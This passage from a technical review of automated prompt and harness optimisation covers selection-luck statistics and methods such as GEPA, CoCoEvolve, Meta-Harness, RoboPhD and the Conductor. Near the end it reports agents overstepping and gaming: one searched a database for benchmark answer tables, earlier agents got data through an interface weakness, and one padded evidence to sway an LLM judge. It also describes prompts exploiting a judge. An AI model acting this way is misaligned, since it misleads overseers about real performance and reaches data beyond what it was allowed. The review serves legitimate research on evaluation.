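or 6.5 points, so scores of 63% and 77% will both be common. The program then picks the highest. Since all the true accuracies are equal, it simply picks the prompt with the luckiest error. For thirty independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore

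70 + 2.04 × 6.5 ≈ 83%.

The developer sees an improvement of 13 points, although no prompt is better than any other and none exploits the metric. In about nine searches out of ten, the winner scores at least 80%. The table shows the same calculation for searches of other sizes, always with a true accuracy of 70%.

| Prompts tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Winner's expected score on 50 cases | Winner's expected score on 200 cases |
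|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 74% | 72% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80% | 75% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 83% | 77% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 86% | 78% |

In a real search some prompts are better than others, and choosing the top score does find better ones on average. Suppose the true accuracies of the thirty prompts are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 50 cases, the winner will score about 14.6 points above the average prompt, of which 2.6 points reflect a real difference in accuracy. On 200 cases, the lead falls to 9.0 points, but the real part rises to 4.2. Testing on more cases therefore makes the winning score less inflated and also improves the choice of prompt.

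The calculation assumes that each prompt has its own cases, but programs normally score all the prompts on the same ones, so the scores rise and fall together. Suppose that the worker always solves 60% of cases, never solves 20%, and has an even chance on the other 20%, whatever the prompt. Accuracy is still 70%. If the 50 cases happen to include many that the worker always solves, all thirty scores go up and no prompt gains an advantage. Only the even-chance cases can separate the prompts, and they contribute a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.25 / 50), about 3.2 points. The winner's expected score is then 70 + 2.04 × 3.2, or about 76%. In general, if the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

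Testing the winning prompt on fresh cases removes the inflation. Luck on those cases had no influence on which prompt was chosen, so its expected score is 70% again. With 50 cases, the score still has a standard error of 6.5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The fresh cases can be used this way only once. If a developer runs five finalists on them and reports the best score, they have become a second validation set and the score is inflated again.

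### Inflation in published searches

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes two searches for a better prompt for a model that asks clarifying questions. The first search produced a gain of 87%, measured on the same tasks used to pick the winning prompt. On 24 fresh tasks the gain was 0.027, which was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The second search used separate tasks for searching, choosing and the final evaluation, and the rule for adopting a new prompt was fixed in advance. It found nothing better than the original prompt.

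*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores on several benchmarks, using a deliberately simple optimiser. Like APE, the optimiser has a model write instructions from a few training examples, then keeps the one that scores highest on a fixed validation set. On AIME-2025 with GPT-4.1 mini, the winning prompt scored 80.0% on validation and 48.0% on the test set. On IFBench, the winning prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test set. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's curse, the statistical name for this inflation of the winner's validation score.

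Luck explains much of the gap on AIME but less of it on IFBench. Chen's rollout totals are consistent with testing twenty prompts on 15 AIME cases. By the formula above, if all twenty had a true accuracy of 48%, the best would score about 24 points too high by luck, out of a gap of 32. On IFBench the totals are consistent with twenty prompts on 30 cases, for which the formula gives about 17 points out of a gap of 45. Much of the remaining IFBench gap probably comes from the benchmark itself, since Liu and colleagues note that its validation and test cases may come from different distributions. Scores on a fresh test set would reveal both problems but would not show how much of the gap each one causes.

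More searching can make the final prompt worse. When Chen increased the rollouts on LiveBench's mathematics questions from 620 to 1,860, validation accuracy rose but test accuracy fell. The result comes from a single run per model.

One proposed remedy is to resample the validation cases. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among about ten prompts using 30 validation cases. It draws 20 random samples of 30 from those cases, with repeats allowed, and picks the prompt that scores highest in the most samples. When the team made the candidates more varied without this step, accuracy fell by 1.2%. Resampling can expose a prompt whose lead depends on two or three cases, but it can't correct for the chance that the 30 cases as a whole favour a particular prompt.

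### How much the search adds

If much of a winning prompt's lead is luck, a complex search may add less than its scores suggest. In August 2026, Chang and Chen tested this idea in *Naive Prompt Optimization* with a method they call NPO. It keeps a single prompt, with no population of candidates or Pareto set. The worker runs with that prompt, a teacher model uses feedback from those runs to revise it, and the cycle repeats.

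Chang and Chen report that NPO matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grew with stronger teacher models. Their explanation is that a model that can work out why a prompt failed needs fewer attempts to fix it. In interactive games, NPO was broadly competitive with GEPA, but GRPO did better on some tasks that were less suited to prompt optimisation, where a longer or better search through prompts might not help. Chang and Chen call their results preliminary.

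Chen's plain optimiser, which does not read the worker's mistakes, is a harder test. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, it and GEPA both averaged 61.14%, but it used 1,761 rollouts per task and GEPA used 3,936. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and 4.7 higher on LiveBench's mathematics questions, while the plain optimiser scored 5 points higher on HoVer and 4 higher on PUPA. The plain optimiser's HoVer score comes from a second run with about 7,000 rollouts, after a first run with 620 scored 9 points lower. Using the first run instead would put its average 1.5 points below GEPA's. Most of these results are single runs, so they do not establish a ranking.

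Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite in their own comparison, where GEPA's Pareto rule beat greedy selection by about six points on Qwen3 8B. The teacher-strength result could explain the difference, because a weak writer may need a wider search to find a good prompt. No published experiment has varied the writer and the search rule together while holding the rollouts fixed. For now, the evidence supports running a simple loop first and switching to a complex one only if it scores higher on fresh cases on the same budget.

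### What a fresh test set cannot remove

In the notation used earlier, the total error in a reported score is

Ŝ − J = (Ŝ − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − J).

Selection luck and overfitting both contribute to Ŝ − Ĵ, and a fresh test set removes their effect. Reward hacking contributes to the proxy gap, Ĵ − J, which remains as long as the same metric scores the fresh cases.

Suppose one of the thirty prompts tells the worker to use a phrase that makes the judge more likely to pass an answer. The worker still sorts 70% of emails correctly, but the judge passes 85%. With 50 cases per prompt, this prompt wins about six searches in ten, and a prompt without the phrase wins the others by luck. With 500 cases per prompt, the best score among the other prompts is about 74%, so the prompt with the phrase wins almost every time. It scores about 85% again on a fresh test set. Testing on more cases reduces the effect of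 luck, which makes the program more likely to select the exploit.

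## Agents with tools, and models trained to write prompts

Most of the optimisers described so far write each new prompt in a single model call, from evidence that a program has picked out. GEPA's reflecting model, for example, reads three traces and the feedback on them. Some researchers replace this call with an agent, a language model that works in a loop and uses tools, so it can read logs, look up past attempts and run tests before it proposes a change. Others train the weights of the model that writes the instructions, using the worker's score as the reward.

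### Editing the harness as well as the prompt

An agent that can edit files can rewrite both the prompt and the harness, the code around the worker. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the harness around a fixed model made a sixfold difference to performance on one benchmark.

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent searched for a better harness for a model that repairs software. The harness it found keeps the original prompts but adds a check on each submission. If the submission changes no source code, the harness returns a message that an empty submission cannot fix anything. Unlike a prompt asking the worker not to submit an empty answer, this code can check every submission.

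### An optimiser that investigates before it edits

Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe an optimiser called CoCoEvolve in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*. Half of the ten authors work at Snowflake, a data-platform company whose coding agent does CoCoEvolve's editing. They use "meta-reflection" to mean reasoning from the whole search history and from live experiments, whereas ordinary reflection uses only one prompt's failures.

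Their main test is DABStep, a set of 450 questions about payment processing, such as how much a merchant paid in fees over a month. The worker is an agent with written instructions, a tool that turns questions into database queries, a document search and a calculator that works out the fee on one transaction. The search used 300 questions, and the team held out the other 150. Each of the 100 rounds went as follows:

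1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The archive is a grid that keeps the best version in each cell, so unusual versions can survive beside the top scorer.
2. The program picks one training question that the parent probably gets wrong.
3. It writes a request containing the question, the worker's result on it and a ledger of recent strategies with their effect on the score. A separate model call reads the ledger and decides whether to continue with a current strategy, ask for a new one or just make small improvements.
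4. The agent investigates. It can query the payment database, read any earlier version and its traces, find out which versions solved a given question, and look up which edits broke it again.
5. The agent edits the worker's instructions, its tool descriptions, and the programs and tables in the database that the tools use.
6. It deploys the draft as a temporary agent, tries it on training questions and repairs what fails.
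7. The program scores the finished version on the target question and a sample of others, records the results and decides whether the version enters the archive.

Step 2 matters because one question takes the worker 3 to 10 minutes, so a full pass over the training set takes 15 to 50 hours of agent time. The program therefore runs each version on only some of the questions and predicts the rest. Its prediction ŝ for a question is the average score on the questions already run, weighted by how similar each one is. It then ranks the unsolved questions by

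gain(τ) = (1 − ŝ(τ)) × δ(τ) × Σ κ(τ,τ′),

where κ is the similarity between two questions, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over the whole training set. The factor δ is 1 if any version in the archive has solved the question. Otherwise it halves each time the agent works on the question without success. To take invented numbers, a question with a predicted score of 0.2 and a total similarity of 40 has a gain of 32. After two failed attempts the gain is 8, and the program will probably send the agent elsewhere. The formula favours questions that the worker gets wrong and that resemble many others, because a fix for one of those is likely to help with the rest.

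The biggest improvement came from how the agent handled the fee rules. Several rules can match one transaction, and the documents did not make clear which applies. The agent read the trace of an earlier version, used database queries to test its interpretations against a known total for one merchant, and concluded that all the matching fees add up. It then replaced the single-transaction calculator with a program that totals fees over any set of transactions. GEPA could change only the instruction text, so it left the old calculator in place. GEPA's worker called the calculator once for each of 26 transactions, added the results itself and got 19.51 instead of 19.36.

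The agent also changed the definition of a domestic transaction, which affected 70% of the 138,236 rows in the data. Yoo and colleagues describe this as correcting a silent bug in the original, and they may well be right. But the search keeps a definition because it raises the score, so it would adopt a mistaken one as readily if the answer key used it. The held-out questions would not expose the mistake, because they are scored with the same key.

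### How much each part contributes

The table combines the comparison on DABStep with the ablations, which are searches with one part removed or altered. GEPA and Meta-Harness started from the same worker and also had 100 rounds. Each row comes from one search or from scoring the starting version once.

| Optimiser | Training questions correct, of 300 | Held-out questions correct, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
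| None (starting version) | 101 | 47 |
| GEPA | 142 | 59 |
| Meta-Harness, with tools for testing drafts | 235 | 118 |
| CoCoEvolve, published run | 286 | 137 |
| CoCoEvolve, second run with the same settings | 248 | 114 |
| One model call instead of an agent | 101 | 47 |
| Agent that cannot test its drafts | 202 | 98 |
| Target questions picked at random | 95 | 42 |
| Target questions picked with scrambled similarities | 113 | 51 |
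| No ledger and no access to earlier versions | 234 | 116 |
| Ledger only | 210 | 99 |
| Access to earlier versions only | 242 | 119 |

The published run beat Meta-Harness by 19 held-out questions. The second run, with the same model and settings, did slightly worse than both Meta-Harness and the version with no history. The two runs differed by 23 questions, which is more than most of the differences in the table. The DABStep results therefore do not establish that the history tools help, although they are central to the paper's argument.

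Two effects are probably too large to be due to that kind of luck. A single model call never produced a version that passed the first scoring gate, and an agent sent to badly chosen questions finished close to where it started. The benefit of testing drafts is less certain on DABStep, but results on a geometry problem support it. In that problem, the optimiser writes a program that places 13 points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Over three searches each, the average score was 0.0260 for the single call, 0.0270 for an agent that could not test drafts, and 0.0307 for one that could, with standard deviations below 0.0004.

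One of the ablations shows the role of chance. The starting instructions listed only five merchants, from an old version of the data, so the worker could answer "Not Applicable" for the others without looking them up. The agent with no history found this fault while working on a question that the correction also helped with, so the new version survived. The agent with only the ledger found it in its first round, while working on a question that the correction didn't help with. The program rejected the correction, and later versions inherited the old list.

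The team's other claims vary in strength. On HotpotQA, which has no live system to probe, CoCoEvolve scored 79.3% on held-out questions and GEPA scored 68.3%, but each score comes from a single search. On the held-out part of a set of 103 data-engineering tasks, CoCoEvolve led GEPA by 77.4% to 73.6%, a difference of two tasks. On the AIME competition problems, between 17% and 27% of answers changed between right and wrong when the team reran the same prompt, so they draw no conclusion there. CoCoEvolve's 95.2% on DABStep's hard questions tops the public leaderboard, but that figure covers all 450 questions, including the 300 it trained on. It scored 92.8% on the held-out hard questions. According to a footnote, the benchmark's maintainers had not validated the leaderboard score.

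### Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness gives its agent less guidance. The program keeps a folder for every past candidate, with its code, scores and full traces, and the agent searches the folders with ordinary text commands. The agent can build on any past candidate, because no fixed rule determines which one it starts from. In the published experiments, the agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and a typical search tested about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. A single evaluation could produce ten million tokens of logs, far too much for one request. In the most demanding test, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

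This access lets the agent compare several earlier attempts. In one search, the first candidates combined changes to the program's structure with changes to the wording of its prompt, and they scored worse than the original. The agent suspected the wording changes that the candidates shared, so it separated the two kinds of change. It then tried a smaller addition, which became the best candidate of the run. GEPA's reflecting model could not make this comparison because it reads the traces of only one parent.

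Lee and colleagues tested how much the logs help on text classification, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the worker. When the agent could read only the earlier code and scores, its median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries of the runs raised this to 34.9%. With the full traces it was 50.0%. These scores come from the examples that guided the search, but luck inflates a median much less than a maximum. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, described earlier, reading the worker's answers hardly helped. Their optimiser was a small model that read three answers and changed only the prompt, so a stronger agent that can read and change more may be able to use the logs better.

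The ablation also measures something different from the one on DABStep, because CoCoEvolve's version without history still read its parent's traces, whereas Meta-Harness's restricted versions read none. The two studies are consistent if an agent gains a lot from seeing how the worker failed and little from seeing how older versions failed.

The chosen harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people. Most of the gain came from one set, which asks for the criminal charge in a legal case. The score on that set rose from 29% to 45%, while the score on a chemistry set fell from 16% to 14%.

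The result on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, needs more caution because Lee and colleagues searched and reported on the same tasks. They argue that the set is too small to split and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the worker, the harness their search produced solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built one it started from, a lead of about one and a half tasks. The team checked the code by hand and with text searches for strings copied from the tasks. These checks would catch a memorised file name, but they do not correct the inflation from choosing the best of many harnesses on the same tasks used for the final score.

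### A meta-agent that asks its operator for tools

Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, lets the agent choose the models as well as rewrite everything around them. His system, RoboPhD, evolves a complete Python program that may call any of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose prices differ by a factor of about ten. In each round, RoboPhD scores three candidate programs on a fresh random batch of 14 or 20 training examples and updates a ranking like the one used for chess players. A coding agent then reads the candidates' code and results and writes the next candidate.

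The operator sets a target cost per question, τ. For a batch of n examples with quality scores q and average cost c̄, a candidate's score is

S = (100/n) × [Σq − max(0, (c̄ − τ)/λ)].

Spending up to the target, τ, doesn't lower the score. Beyond it, each λ of overspending lowers the score as much as one wrong answer, and Borthwick settled on a λ of one tenth of τ. Suppose the target is 8 cents, so λ is 0.8 cents, and a candidate gets 17 of 20 problems right. At 8 cents it scores 85. At 9.6 cents the overspending counts as two wrong answers and it scores 75, so the extra spending raises the score only if it fixes more than two further problems.

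With this incentive, the agent designed its own ways to divide work among models. In the best program for DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, models from three companies each write a solution. The program runs all three and accepts the majority result. It calls more models, or uses one as a judge, only when the results disagree. It solved 87.3% of 900 held-out problems at 5.4 cents each, while the best general-purpose agent on the public leaderboard solved 84.9% at 24.7 cents. The choice of models may matter less than the design. On a task of searching for scientific papers, the leading program used six models and scored 0.510 on held-out queries. When Borthwick repeated the search with only GPT-5.4-mini available, the result scored 0.493.

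At the end of each session, the coding agent writes a reflection that includes change requests to the human operator. The agent asked for results in a more convenient format, fuller documentation and, above all, a way to try the paper-search tools that its programs would use through an interface called MCP. One note reads "Still no way to run against the live MCP server. Sixth session, sixth request". Borthwick then gave it read-only access. In the run that produced the leading program, 14 of 19 reflections mention the new access, and in one case a trial search returned the paper that the starting program had missed. Because a person decides on the agent's requests in RoboPhD, the operator can refuse one that would bring the agent too close to the scoring, whereas CoCoEvolve's designers decide in advance what the agent can reach.

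CoCoEvolve, Meta-Harness and RoboPhD do not change any model's weights. *RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change the worker's weights as well as its harness. In each round, the agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, decides whether to edit the harness, fine-tune the worker on the worker's own successful runs, or have the worker revise its answers. The agent also keeps notes on which kind of change worked in which situation, and these become part of its own harness. Over five rounds with Qwen3-4B as the worker, the full system averaged 51.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.1% when the agent could only edit the harness and 42.4% when it could only fine-tune. Without the notes, the average was 45.5%, which suggests that some of the gain comes from a better optimiser rather than just more attempts.

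### A model trained to instruct other models

Reinforcement learning can also train the model that writes the instructions to write better ones. A well-documented case is the Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model of 7 billion parameters to direct seven worker models, most of them much larger. The Conductor writes new instructions for each problem, whereas GEPA produces one prompt for all inputs.

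The Conductor reads a problem, reasons about it and writes a plan of up to five steps. Three lists in the plan give the worker for each step, the instruction for that worker, and the earlier answers the worker may read. In one example, where the problem is to count certain sections of an array, the Conductor tells one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement "the algorithm described by the previous agent" in Python. The harness runs the steps in order, and the last worker's output becomes the answer.

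The reward depends only on that output. It is 0 if the harness cannot read the plan, 0.5 if the plan runs but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The training method is GRPO, as in the comparison with GEPA, and it compares several plans for the same problem. Each plan's advantage is

A = (r − mean)/std,

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the first two more likely, the third a little less likely and the unreadable one much less likely. If all four succeed, the problem has no effect on the weights. Nothing in the reward refers to the wording of the instructions or the choice of workers, so the Conductor learns about both only through the answers they lead to.

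Training used 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and ran for 200 steps on batches of 256 samples. The workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode. All date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

The table gives results on three benchmarks not used in training. One comparison uses the best score Nielsen and colleagues could find or produce for each single worker with its maximum budget. In the other, everything runs under the same controlled settings.

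| Benchmark | Best single worker, maximum budget | Conductor | Best single worker, controlled settings | Conductor, controlled settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 93.3 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 84.8 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 81.3 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 37.5 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 37.8 |

The Conductor leads in every row, but by less than three points when the workers have their full budgets. It makes three worker calls on average, so some of its lead over a single worker reflects extra computation. Methods that also make several calls, such as asking one worker to revise its own answer up to five times, are a fairer comparison, and the Conductor beat all of those too.

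Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible instructions but did not have workers check one another. By the end it assigned planners, asked workers to share their reasoning and added steps to verify and refine an answer. It often used three or four steps on hard coding problems, and typically one or two on factual questions. It also came to rely almost entirely on the three strongest workers. Nielsen and colleagues then trained a version with random subsets of the workers available, so that it would learn to use whichever ones it had. When restricted to the open models, this version outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%.

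The team trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, to separate the effect of choosing workers from the effect of writing instructions. It converged on the same mix of workers, but the larger Conductor scored higher on coding problems. The team attributes the difference to better instructions, and the instructions they reproduce are consistent with this. The larger model may also have ordered the steps better or passed the right answers along, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

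Another version could name itself as a worker. After reading the answer its first plan produced, it could write a second plan or stop. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did worse than expected, this version moved work to Claude and Gemini in its second plan, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0.

### What a stronger optimiser can reach

The Conductor has no access to files or scoring code. It can affect its reward only through the workers' answers, and on these problems it is rewarded when those answers match a known solution. If an LLM judge supplied the reward instead, training would reinforce any instruction that led workers to write answers the judge overrates. The habit of writing such instructions would be harder to find than a bad line in a prompt, because the Conductor writes new instructions for each problem and the habit is in its weights.

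An agent with a shell or a database connection can look for information that nobody put in its request. During the DABStep comparison, the Meta-Harness agent repeatedly searched the company's database for tables whose names suggested they held the benchmark's questions or evaluation data. No such tables existed, and Yoo and colleagues treat the searches as wasted effort. The agent was allowed to see its results on the training questions, so it was doing nothing forbidden. But if someone had stored the held-out questions in that database, the same queries could have found them. In earlier RoboPhD work, one agent got data it should not have had through a weakness in a programming interface, and another read the results of previous runs.

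Designers differ in what they let the agent see. When *HERO* (2026) tested Meta-Harness against its own method, the agent could not access the evaluation examples or their correct answers. The agent in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* receives a comparison between the files its worker edited and the files that the correct fix changes. This makes its diagnosis much better, but also gives the agent part of the answers to its training problems.

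An agent can influence its score even when it cannot see the answers. In Borthwick's paper-search task, an LLM judge decides whether most of the papers are relevant, using only passages supplied by the program under test. Borthwick anticipated that a program could learn to paraphrase its evidence increasingly favourably, so the harness accepts only word-for-word quotations. The agent then discovered that sending more evidence raised the score. The average reached 1,257 characters per paper, and the longest tenth ran to about 4,700 or more. The judge's fees did not count towards the cost target, so longer evidence did not count against the agent. Borthwick set a limit of 2,500 characters and told the agent about it. In the next comparable run, the agent wrote a program that cut its evidence off at 2,400 characters.

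## What optimised prompts contain and whether their gains transfer

Optimised prompts are often several times as long as the prompts they replace. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on an agent that researches questions and writes reports with citations, and its two system prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. Some of the added text describes methods that suit any question of the same kind. The rest records particular questions that the optimiser read, and helps little with other questions.

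### Rules, warnings, examples and answers

Agrawal and colleagues show one of GEPA's Wikipedia prompts next to the line it started from. The new prompt explains the task and its two input fields, then lists lessons. The worker should avoid "merely paraphrasing the original question", presumably because earlier queries did that. If the first summary covers a song and the question asks for the album, the query should look for the album. The output should be "a clear, concise question or keyword phrase". Apart from the sample query about Madeira's population, nearly all of the new prompt would help with questions on any subject.

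The rules that Nguyen and colleagues obtained for their household agent are shorter and more practical. The worker should "open closed receptacles before taking" an object, for example, and "stop once the goal is satisfied". These rules apply to any task in the simulated house but are of little use on a shopping site. Other additions would fit almost any prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) quotes one that an optimiser inserted, which begins "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly".

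MIPROv2 and some other optimisers also add worked examples. A worked example teaches the worker the expected steps and format, which apply to other cases, but it also contains the answer to a training case.

The prompts from Lumer and colleagues show the clearest memorisation of a benchmark. Sections headed "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints" list training questions with their answers and sources. The answers include a product name for one company and a policy date for one central bank. These sections fill 52% of the winning prompt for the orchestrator, the model that plans the work, and 39% of the prompt for the researcher, the model that searches.

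Facts about a subject are harder to classify. For example, GEPA's prompt for AMD processors warns about a missing library function. The warning is a fact, but it matters to every program written for that processor. A sentence can be treated as a general lesson if it would still help after the training cases were replaced with others from the same source.

### Which edits help on which tasks

Gong and Wen studied the effect of individual edits by comparing each prompt in the records of real searches with the next version. They noted what the optimiser had changed and how much accuracy rose or fell on a fixed set of questions. Their main analysis covers 2,095 edits by MIPROv2, and they used another 17,708 by TextGrad and GEPA as a rougher check. The searches used five worker models and 11 benchmarks, and they sorted the benchmarks into five groups, such as mathematics and logic.

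They described the edits in three ways. GPT-4o scored every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, including clarity, irrelevant material and requests that the worker monitor its own reasoning. One program counted basic items such as words and worked examples. Another searched the inserted text for four kinds of phrase: requests to reason step by step, numbered steps, general reminders ("make sure to", "do not") and requests for brevity or simplicity.

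Comparing edits with and without a feature can mislead, because optimisers don't add text at random. Suppose an optimiser makes 100 edits to weak prompts and 100 to strong ones. Any edit to a weak prompt gains 10 points, and any edit to a strong prompt gains nothing. The optimiser adds a reminder in 80 of the edits to weak prompts and 20 of the edits to strong ones. Edits with a reminder gain 8 points on average and the others gain 2, even though the reminders have no effect.

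Gong and Wen corrected for this with inverse probability weighting. A statistical model estimates e, the probability that an edit adds the feature, from the situation before the edit: the prompt's length and number of examples, its room for improvement, the optimiser, worker and dataset, and the step in the search. If P is the overall share of edits that add the feature, each edit gets the weight

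w = P/e if it adds the feature, and w = (1 − P)/(1 − e) if it does not.

In the invented example, P is 0.5, so a reminder added to a weak prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and one added to a strong prompt gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both weighted averages are then 5 points, so the false effect disappears.

With so many combinations of feature and task group, several will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, four associations remained.

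| What the edit added | Task group | Difference in accuracy change (points) | Datasets behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or redundant material, by GPT-4o's score | Sequential | −6.0 | One: joining the last letters of words |
| Requests to monitor one's own reasoning, by GPT-4o's score | Sequential | +6.2 | The same one |
| General reminders | Mathematics | −10.3 | Two, but mostly MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems |
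| Requests for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 | Two, with similar effects |

The result for requests to be brief is the most consistent, with differences of −9.9 points on Boolean expressions and −7.1 on a puzzle about coin flips. Gong and Wen suggest that these requests keep the worker from writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers, which lowered a coding score, may have worked in a similar way.

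The result on reminders is weaker. Before adjustment, the difference was −27.7 points on MultiArith, based on 64 edits, and −1.9 on GSM8K, the other mathematics set, based on 14. Accuracy on mathematics averaged 97% at the start, so an edit could lower it much more than raise it. Gong and Wen found almost no relationship between room for improvement and gain across all tasks, but that doesn't rule out a relationship on mathematics alone. They note that optimisers may add reminders when a prompt is already failing. Their weights cannot correct for that because the model does not include the search's earlier failures.

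Adding worked examples appeared to raise accuracy by 32 points on mathematics and 24 points on questions that combine several facts, and to lower it by 4 points on the letters task. These figures come from the uncorrected part of the analysis. Accuracy on mathematics started at 97%, so a 32-point gain can only mean that the examples repaired prompts that earlier edits had damaged, or that the estimate is wrong.

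Gong and Wen also experimented directly on a small model. When they added an instruction to reason step by step and mark the final answer, its score on 25 GSM8K problems rose from 28% to 60%. In the search records, step-by-step phrases were associated with slightly lower mathematics scores, though the association was not significant after correction. A precise procedure may help where a vague request to reason does not, and the marked answer may have been easier for the checking program to find. Gong and Wen's attempt to predict which new task groups would benefit from optimisation did worse than chance, so their list offers hypotheses to test but is not yet a guide for choosing edits.

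In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general reminders more directly. They used four optimisers to improve two coding agents, MiniSWE and Codex, on each of two benchmarks, a set of 97 banking-service tasks and the command-line set Terminal-Bench 2. This produced 16 evolved agents. They isolated two groups of related changes from each of eight evolved agents. They then added each group separately to the starting agent and compared the effect with that of a generic reminder to check tools and verify results.

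The specific changes gave a higher average success rate than the reminder in 15 of 16 comparisons. With the reminder alone, the starting agents' success rates went from 27.4% to 27.8%, from 30.3% to 28.6% and from 69.9% to 65.7%, and one stayed at 65.9%. Because the team added the text themselves, the result doesn't depend on when an optimiser chose to add it. However, some of the specific changes were to code, so the comparison isn't only between two kinds of instruction. Useful changes can also interfere with one another. In two of the eight cases, both on the banking tasks, one group of changes alone did better than the complete evolved agent.

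### The part of the instructions that mattered

Nguyen and colleagues asked which part of an agent's instructions produces the gain. Optimising only the control rules raised success on ALFWorld, while optimising the whole text did not. The worker model, Qwen2.5-7B, already phrased its actions correctly, but it repeated failed actions, tried to take things from closed containers and stopped too early. The new rules address those faults.

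The gains were largest on the tasks where these faults matter most, though there were few tasks of each type. The worker solved 8 more of the 18 tasks that require examining an object under a lamp, and 7 more of the 31 that require cleaning an object and putting it away. It solved one fewer on two other types of task.

Optimising only the role, strategy or format part raised success by 3.0, 0.7 and 0.7 points, none of which was statistically significant. In all three cases the optimiser left the part empty, so the worker had the same instructions as the starting agent and the differences are noise. The optimiser found no useful strategy text within 32 rollouts, but such text might still help. In a second set of searches, with 60 rollouts per part, the optimiser kept text in all four parts. The gains from role, strategy and format then added up to zero. The control rules gained 5.2 points,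 which was less than half their gain in the first searches and not statistically significant.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that optimising an agent's instructions helps when its mistakes recur and a short general rule can prevent them. They use this to explain why the optimiser accepted no changes on WebShop. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two benchmarks and one small worker model.

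### New topics and repeated searches

Lumer and colleagues designed their experiment to separate lessons from memory. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report. The reward is zero if the report gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it is a weighted average of four citation scores: whether the links work (weight 0.25), whether the sources are relevant (0.30), whether they support the claims (0.30) and whether the numbering is correct (0.15). LLM judges grade relevance and support.

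The team grouped questions by source article and put each group into only one of three sets, so no article behind a test question appeared during the search. The training and validation sets had 24 questions each, and the test set had 500. GPT-5.4 was the worker, and GPT-5.5 wrote the new prompts. After 240 rollouts, the winning prompt had raised the reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation set, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test set.

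Two more searches with different random seeds also produced gains. The test gains across the three searches were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112, and the 95% confidence interval for each excluded zero. The validation gains were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, so reporting validation scores would have overstated the improvement by between 0.034 and 0.160.

The memorised answers look like the obvious cause. To test this, the team reran the starting prompt and the first search's winning prompt on the training questions, and also ran both on 96 new questions about the same articles.

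| Questions | Number | Gain from the winning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Validation questions used to choose it | 24 | 0.202 |
| Training questions | 24 | 0.090 |
| New questions on training topics with answers in the prompt | 48 | 0.071 |
| New questions on the other training topics | 48 | 0.154 |
| Test questions on unseen topics | 500 | 0.079 |

The prompt improved results about as much on questions whose answers it contained as on topics it had never covered. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key did not raise the score, and that the high validation score came mostly from luck in selecting the winning prompt, as the earlier calculation of inflated scores would predict.

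The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison on the training questions is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The gain varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so its average over 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065. A true gain of 0.2 on the memorised questions would be less than two standard errors from the measured 0.090. The experiment's design is better evidence, because the validation questions shared no topics with the training questions, so a list of training answers could hardly have raised the validation score.

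The key also had little room to raise the training score, because the agent gave the correct answer 92% of the time with either prompt. On a task where the worker often fails to find the answer, a memorised key could raise the training score a great deal. In a narrow field where the same questions recur, it could also raise the test score.

The part of the prompt that transferred was a set of reporting rules, which told the agent to give its answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. On 200 of the test questions, the scores for working links, relevance and support each rose by about 0.09. But answering first sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it used to hedge. Overall, 12 answers changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong.

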